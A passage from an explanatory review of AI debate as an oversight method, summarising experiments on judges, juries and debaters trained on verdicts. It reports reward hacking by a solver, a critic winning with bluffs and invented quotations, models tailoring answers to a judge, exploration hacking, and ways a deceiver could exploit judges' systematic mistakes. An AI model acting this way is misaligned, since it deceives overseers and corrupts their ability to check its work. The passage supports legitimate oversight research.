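Overall accuracy can hide this benefit. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time. A judge who always agrees with it is also right 84% of the time, but rewards wrong answers as much as right ones, so training gives the model no incentive to improve. If the judge instead accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones after a debate, the judge's accuracy falls to about 75%, but right answers now earn the model more reward on average than wrong ones. In the actual results, open consultancy was more accurate overall than open debate on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the two were about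 equal for the strongest judge, while weaker judges were more accurate with consultancy.

Judges also rejected a consultant's wrong answer less often when the consultant had chosen it than when the experimenters had assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average, so the judge struggles with them too. If so, tests with assigned falsehoods make the judge's task look easier than it would be in practice, even with a model that never tries to deceive anyone.

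The models in these open debates chose what they thought was true rather than what they expected the judge to accept. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model will put the judge's views ahead of its own in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. They used moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. They recorded the views of four models and kept the 145 questions on which every model answered consistently.

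They then told a model that it had to convince a judge, described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's own view, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. Models abandoned their own view much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge. So instructions to persuade are enough to make a model pick its answer partly to suit the judge. The experiment can't show how often this leads a judge to a false answer, because the questions have no agreed correct answer.

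The same models won more debates when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, but sincere debaters may have won because the judge already agreed with them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and didn't play the character the debaters had read about. It chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which were sincere, it rated the insincere ones as clearer and more relevant.

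### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike readers of an unfamiliar story, people judging real questions often have strong beliefs about them already. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In the debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false. Both had scientific sources to cite, and the judge could question them. In the consultancies, a single copy argued for one side.

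| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Rahman and colleagues report a 15.2-point benefit for judges with mainstream views, but this is the difference between the judges' final accuracy with debate and with consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. The judges' accuracy rose by only 6.9 points during debates. About half of the 15.2 points comes from how badly they did with consultancy.

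The consultancies also provide some evidence that truth has an advantage even when nobody refutes the lie. Consultants with the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, while consultants with the wrong answer misled 51% of those who had started out right. Accuracy still didn't rise, partly because far more judges had started out right than wrong. In a debate, the honest side can therefore be more persuasive without improving accuracy much if the judge was probably right to begin with.

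Carro and colleagues studied prior beliefs again in their 2026 experiments, using ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a narrower question about the topic, with three turns each of up to 100 words. One defended a prepared true statement and the other a prepared false one. Neither the debaters nor the judges had a hidden source, so the debaters' advantage was what they knew and how well they argued.

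The experiments involved 507 people across five versions, and each person saw only one debate or consultancy. The two voting results in the table combine the answers of people who judged debates individually or before a group discussion.

| What happened | Correct before | Correct after reading the arguments | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
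| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion between people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains for ordinary debate and for both kinds of voting were statistically significant, and the other changes were not. Debate therefore corrected more mistakes than it caused, while consultancy didn't improve accuracy.

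Some of the 16-point gain from debate could have come from guessing, because these judges started below 50% and someone who gives up a false belief and then guesses will be right half the time. The reported percentages imply that 53 of 92 people answered correctly after the debate, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that debate can make people doubt a false belief, but weaker evidence that it leaves them able to identify the truth.

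Confident judges were more reliable. Of the people who judged a debate alone or before a discussion, 61.3% were right after the debate. Among the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Trainers could use only confident verdicts, although a deceiver would then have a reason to look for lies that make judges confident.

### Juries of people and models

Confidence-weighted voting gave the highest accuracy in the experiments with people, 65.3%. The fairest comparison is with the 61.3% for individual judges in the combined data, not the 57.6% for people who only read a debate. Compared with individual judges, a majority vote adds about one point and a weighted vote about four. Majority voting gave the correct decision in 45 of 72 groups and weighted voting in 47, only two more.

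If three people were each right 61.3% of the time and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote would be right 66.7% of the time. Voting helps less when people make the same mistakes, as they often do when a false answer fits a common misconception. A deceiver who knows that a jury will vote has another reason to choose such an answer.

Discussion hardly changed the accuracy of the human juries. Mixed groups with two AI models improved slightly, but the change could easily be due to chance.

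The results were less encouraging when Carro and colleagues used AI models as judges. Most of the models could already answer many of the questions correctly without assigned beliefs.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
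| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a small model, did about as well as random guessing after the debate, even though it had answered many of the questions correctly beforehand.

The experimenters also instructed some model judges to start from a false general belief and others from a true one. Debate strengthened both beliefs in Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it started from the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it started from the false one. Other models were easier to correct, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1%. The judges may have been following their instructions instead of weighing the arguments, so their resistance to correction isn't the same as that of a person who holds a false belief.

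In some panels of model judges, wrong answers spread more easily than right ones. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. When one judge disagreed with the other two, judges abandoned right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong answers 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven showed the same pattern. Making the panel reach a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

Panels of different models with different invented backgrounds showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, judges in the minority abandoned a wrong answer 27.8% of the time and a right one 11.1% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of these panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, but made no reliable difference for panels of seven copies of one model.

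The results from identical panels don't show that lies are inherently more persuasive. The difference wasn't statistically significant in a test that accounted for the judges' confidence, and the judges with false beliefs may have followed their instructions more faithfully. The evidence of conformity is stronger. In panels of three that didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer about three times as often as those in the majority. Adding more copies of one model to a jury may therefore do little to protect the jury against a lie that persuades that model.

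### When one person can convince a group

Research on human groups suggests that the truth spreads best when someone can demonstrate it. A well-known example is a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which cards to turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A, often along with the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. The psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil reported in 1998 that 9% of students solved the puzzle alone, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

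In 1986, the group problem-solving researchers Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis set out the conditions that make an answer demonstrable. The group must share a system for settling the question, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to use it. The member with the right answer must be able and willing to explain it, and the others must be able to recognise that it is right. On mathematical problems that meet these conditions, one member with the right answer can often convince the group. On questions of vocabulary or general knowledge, that member usually needs another member's support, and on matters of opinion the group tends to adopt the majority's view.

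These conditions help explain the mixed results for AI debate. Genuine quotations let the honest debater demonstrate what happened in a story. Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles also had demonstrable answers, but the judge often couldn't recognise a correct refutation. Elasky and colleagues' critics helped only when they knew something the judge didn't and the judge checked their claims.

The comparison has an important limit, because the members of these groups were trying to find the right answer. Those who chose the wrong cards had made a natural mistake and had no reason to defend it once they saw the problem. A deceptive debater has a reason to keep defending a false answer, and can choose a question or an answer for which the truth is hard to demonstrate.

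### Who chose the false answer

Most of these experiments gave the liar one false answer that someone else had prepared. The reading questions came with three wrong options, and the experimenters picked the one that other readers had found most tempting. This made the honest side's task harder than a random choice would have. A liar who could choose freely among the three might not have done much better. Rahman and colleagues' claims were either true or false, so each had only one wrong answer. For the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues wrote one false statement for each question. They acknowledge that debates over fixed statements test average cases and not the worst a debater could find.

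An open question such as how to design a water supply has far more wrong answers. Suppose an honest debater beats 84% of prepared lies, as in the human debates about stories. By the earlier escape calculation, a liar would then need only four lies to choose from for an even chance of winning, and 14 for a 91% chance. These chances would be lower if the lies were similar or the liar predicted poorly which would work, but we can't work out by how much from the accuracy for one prepared lie. To find out, experimenters could give the liar several false answers and a description of the judge, and compare its choice with a random one. The game with handwritten digits came close to this, but its debaters could only reveal pixels.

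The liars in these experiments had more freedom over their arguments. Human debaters could write what they liked, and Kenton and colleagues had each AI debater write four versions of every argument and use the one it rated most persuasive. Judges were about as accurate as when the debaters wrote only one version. But four versions is a very small number to search, and the honest debater also chose from four.

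## What happens when debaters are optimised to win

The debaters in those experiments were told to win but were not trained to do so. Experimenters can make a debater more persuasive by having it write many versions of an argument and use the best one, or by training it on the judge's verdicts. Either method could help the honest side, the deceiver or both.

### Choosing the most persuasive argument

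Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge couldn't read. Software marked genuine quotations from the stories. The debaters, which included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1, were far weaker than today's models. They wrote up to 32 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one it expected to persuade the judge. This second model couldn't read the story either, so it had no way to prefer true arguments, and the search could just as well have helped the liar.

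To find out which side optimisation helped, Khan and colleagues held a tournament between 20 debaters. They made the debaters from four models, using different amounts of search and revision, and gave each one an Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. The debaters did better with right answers, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters. On a separate set of questions, judges were also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other.

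Without an opponent, more search had the opposite effect. Judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because the search helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers and had little left to gain, while the search let them try deceptive ways to defend wrong ones.

The table shows how often judges were right when debaters and consultants chose from 16 versions of each argument.

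| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Verified quotations seem to explain much of the honest side's advantage. More persuasive debaters quoted more genuine passages. The AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could also argue, and least accurate when they could argue but not quote. There are probably better passages to support the right answer, so searching for persuasive evidence helps the honest debater more. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a liar could invent a different story.

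The search gave the liar more arguments to choose from, but each liar still had to defend one wrong answer that the experimenters had picked. The honest side searched just as widely. The models also tended to concede when they had to defend a wrong answer, though training could remove this tendency.

### Training on the verdicts

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the same kind of reading question. The model debated itself, writing two speeches at each turn, and the debate continued from both. Training made the model more likely to write speeches like the one that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo tuned on human verdicts, and the training never used the right answers.

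The model's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, a small gain but very unlikely to be due to chance. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, whose answers the judge then accepted 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had before training, while trained consultants repeated themselves and appeared to quote less. Arnesen and colleagues then tested both with GPT-4o, a judge not used in training. How well debaters did with the original judge correlated at 0.98 with how well they did with GPT-4o. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the original judge's quirks.

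The debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy, averaging results across models at different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Two opposed consultants, judged side by side | 75% |
| Two debaters who could reply to each other | 77% |

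Seven of the nine points between the first row and the last came from letting the judge hear both sides, before either debater could reply to the other. Judges were also as accurate in debates with one turn per side, which leave no room for refutation, as in debates with two. The experiment is therefore good evidence for training debaters against each other, but it only weakly supports the idea that lies lose because opponents refute them.

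### Persuasion with and without an opponent

AI systems have since become very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is a reason to worry about a judge who hears from only one AI system, but it doesn't settle what happens when an equally capable system argues the other side. The skill that makes a false claim attractive may also help an honest opponent expose it. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, making models more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy when one model argued alone and raised it when two argued against each other.

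An opponent may not stop a debater from swaying judges with rhetorical devices. In Liu and colleagues' detective debates, padding, jargon and fallacies shifted verdicts even though both sides had a rebuttal. However, the experimenters rewrote only one side's speeches, so the opponent never responded to these devices. Pointing them out might have helped, since participants who correctly identified the side using a device chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This doesn't prove that a warning would work, because people who notice such devices may be better judges anyway.

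The devices were also fairly crude. Liu and colleagues told a model which ones to use when rewriting one side of a debate, and kept the result if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards that side and none away from it. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts could find more effective devices, including some that no experimenter would think of.

### Training against a weaker judge

Developers increasingly use one AI model to rate another's work during training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. This method is vulnerable to reward hacking, where the model being trained gets higher ratings by exploiting the rater's mistakes instead of doing better work. In their 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic reduces this problem.

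The experimenters trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both the solver and the critic, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The solver started slightly below that and soon passed it. The experimenters knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress. The solver could give any answer, so this experiment comes closer than the reading experiments to letting a deceiver choose freely among false claims.

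When the solver trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to add text meant to influence the verdict instead of improving the mathematics. By the time training was 30% complete, one such trick appeared in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's assessments also became more superficial, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a solver trained directly on the right answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on the right answers. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice than the small gain at the peak, because trainers who don't have the right answers can't see when accuracy has peaked and stop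 training at that point.

Two single-player alternatives did worse than the ordinary baseline. When the judge compared two solutions instead of rating one, reward hacking started sooner. When the solver had to number its steps, its accuracy peaked lower and fell quickly. A critic that didn't learn along with the solver gave no benefit in early trials, so apparently both have to be trained together.

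Kenton and colleagues also instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, sometimes clumsily enough to reveal the instruction, but training on the verdicts brought its accuracy back to about the same peak as before. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. This is some of the best evidence that a debater free to choose its answer will choose the truth, but the judge could solve two-thirds of the problems without help. The solver was also only following an instruction to mislead, which is probably easier to train away than a learned habit of deception.

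### What the critic learned

The critic had less reason to be honest. It won only when the judge rejected the solution, so it had to mislead the judge to win against a correct one. At the solver's peak, about three in four solutions were correct. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way whichever instructions it had.

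In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but an honest critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think that current models trained to debate will probably exploit the judge unless trainers restrict them.

Wells and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in a similar experiment. According to Kenton and colleagues, training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections and reward hacking got worse. The model could already solve most of the problems, which may have left the critic with few real mistakes to find. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened the model by limiting its reasoning.

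Longer debates helped when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solver was allowed to reply, the weak judge became almost as accurate as the stronger judge had been without a reply. The solver argued partly through emphatic formatting and accusations, but the judge went back to checking the mathematics.

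Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might learn honesty, forget how to expose lies and then start lying again. Kenton and colleagues found no clear sign of such a cycle when they matched earlier and later versions of the two players against each other. Both players seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the training, but that doesn't prove they had found the best arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* warns of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain winning strategies so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a critic might always withhold a particular objection to keep it hidden from people. The sketch proposes several ways to detect this but concludes that nobody yet knows how to rule it out.

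### Why predictable mistakes are worse than random ones

Suppose two judges are each wrong about 2% of the small claims that debates end on. The first makes random slips, such as misreading a number, and might judge the same claim correctly another day. The second is always wrong about the same 2% of claims. On a test with randomly chosen claims, both score 98%.

The first judge errs at random, accepting any false claim 2% of the time, so a deceiver gains nothing by searching for a better claim, and training on verdicts can't teach it which to choose. The second judge errs on the same claims every time. If the deceiver can steer the debate towards any of 200 unrelated false claims, there is a 98% chance that the second judge is wrong about at least one of them. Training on this judge's verdicts can teach a debater which claims those are, because they win every time.

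Irving and colleagues saw this on a small scale in their game with handwritten digits. The judge's mistakes on random pixels were scattered across the digits, but the liar's successes mostly involved 8s and 9s. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that when AI systems that do safety research are optimised, their mistakes will likewise concentrate where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

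People's existing beliefs are a source of predictable mistakes. Irving and colleagues discuss belief bias, the tendency to evaluate an argument by whether its conclusion seems believable instead of by its logic. They consider a debate in which Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. To correct it, Bob may need premises that both debaters know to be true but the judge doesn't accept.

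Suppose a town has just had a flood of a kind that happens about once a century, and Alice argues that the town can wait to build a flood wall because another such flood is now very unlikely. Many people would find this reasonable. Bob replies that the recent flood doesn't change this year's risk. If the judge disagrees, Bob can split his argument into smaller steps, but each will depend on the idea that a flood in one year doesn't make a flood in the next less likely. Rules that narrow the dispute to a single step will therefore leave the judge to decide the step they get wrong.

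Bob may still succeed, for example by showing records from many rivers in the years after great floods. People did correct false beliefs in experiments by Carro and colleagues. Irving and colleagues expect skilled debaters on both sides to learn to influence belief bias. This would help the truth if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and hurt it otherwise.

Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is right may be unable to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train two versions of their critic. The first learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong. The second was trained to persuade the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy for the critic to learn from.

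Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describe the difference formally. Let H stand for people who answer small questions, with some randomness, and let M be the procedure that uses their answers to settle a large question. Safety requires that M still works with the real H, including its mistakes. Random mistakes can be dealt with by putting each question to enough people. If 70% of people answer a question correctly, a majority of 25 people will be right about 98% of the time. But if 70% share a misconception, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, and asking more people lowers that figure further.

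Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, apply the argument to debates that narrow down to one small claim. They use "judge hacking" to mean exploiting the judge's mistakes. As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win. The important measure is therefore the judge's accuracy on the worst claim a debater can reach, which is hard to predict from average accuracy.

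### Juries with different blind spots

Researchers have discussed juries more than any other proposed remedy. Irving and colleagues suggested a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, and Voudouris and colleagues argued for juries whose members differ from one another. Both proposals depend on the members making different mistakes.

Suppose each of five judges has an independent blind spot covering 2% of claims. A false claim fools three or more of them about once in 13,000 times, so a deceiver who can choose among 200 false claims has a 1.5% chance of finding one that does, compared with 98% against a single judge. If half of each judge's blind spot is instead common to all five, because they learned the same misconception at school, the deceiver's chance rises to about 87%.

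AI judges seem to share many of their mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-model juries 89.61%. If three judges of that accuracy made mistakes independently, a majority would be right about 97% of the time. Trainers could pick models whose mistakes differ, but they would need to know which questions each model gets wrong, and they don't know that for questions they can't answer.

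Having one judge vote repeatedly on the same debate removes only its random mistakes. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate, errors fell by 19%, but further votes brought no improvement, probably because the judge would keep making the remaining mistakes.

Variety among people might mean different professions, countries or political views. Carro and colleagues found some benefit from variety among AI judges who discussed a debate, but they varied the models and the invented backgrounds together, so it isn't clear which helped.

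### Better judges and narrower questions

Irving and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to better judges. Trainers could identify them either by how often they agree with a stronger signal, such as a large majority vote, or by separate tests. Psychologists have had some success predicting belief bias from cognitive ability and open-mindedness. But agreement with the majority is a poor measure when the majority is wrong, and a test detects only the biases its designers thought to include.

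Instructions and practice may help too. Irving and colleagues cite research in which people scored higher on science tests when the questions asked what is known instead of what they believe. In Liu and colleagues' study, participants whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That difference makes a checklist worth testing, but it doesn't show that telling people to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate. A debater could also learn to satisfy the checklist.

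Some biases are easy to counter once trainers know about them. Liu and colleagues' participants were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so trainers could hold every debate in both orders. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges favour longer arguments, and imposed a word limit. Two years later, the critic in Kenton and colleagues' early trials exploited the same preference in a different judge. Such fixes work only for weaknesses that someone has noticed, and a debater in training can find others.

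Another approach is to use debate only for questions that people judge well. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* limits its example to technical questions about AI research, excludes questions that involve value judgements, and assumes that human answers are reliable enough on the questions that people have to judge. But the debaters help decide which questions people have to judge, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary questions may be a poor guide to their accuracy on the ones a deceiver would choose.

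Trainers could also ignore uncertain verdicts. When Khan and colleagues kept only debates where a human judge was at least 75% confident, 65% of the debates remained and 94% of those verdicts were right. This wouldn't help with misconceptions that people are sure of, such as the one in the flood debate.

### Arguments that survive some mistakes

The rules of debate could instead tolerate a certain number of mistakes by the judge. Hilton and Irving discuss the condition "not too many errors in unknown places", under which trainers don't have to know where people make mistakes, as long as people don't make them too often.

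Li and colleagues' limit on fragile arguments, which they designed for a different purpose, illustrates how this could work. In the example with 99 papers, Alice had to claim that at least 66 supported her, so a false conclusion required at least 17 lies. Suppose the judge would wrongly side with her on five of those 17. A random check would still have a 12 in 66 (about 18%) chance of catching her, compared with 26% if the judge made no mistakes. If the rules let her rely on a single paper, one such mistake could have been enough for her to win.

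This protection disappears if the judge's mistakes have a common cause. If all 17 papers use a statistical method that the judge wrongly trusts, no number of checks will catch Alice. The honest side would have to show the judge what is wrong with the method, so the debate would again depend on whether the judge can recognise a correct refutation.
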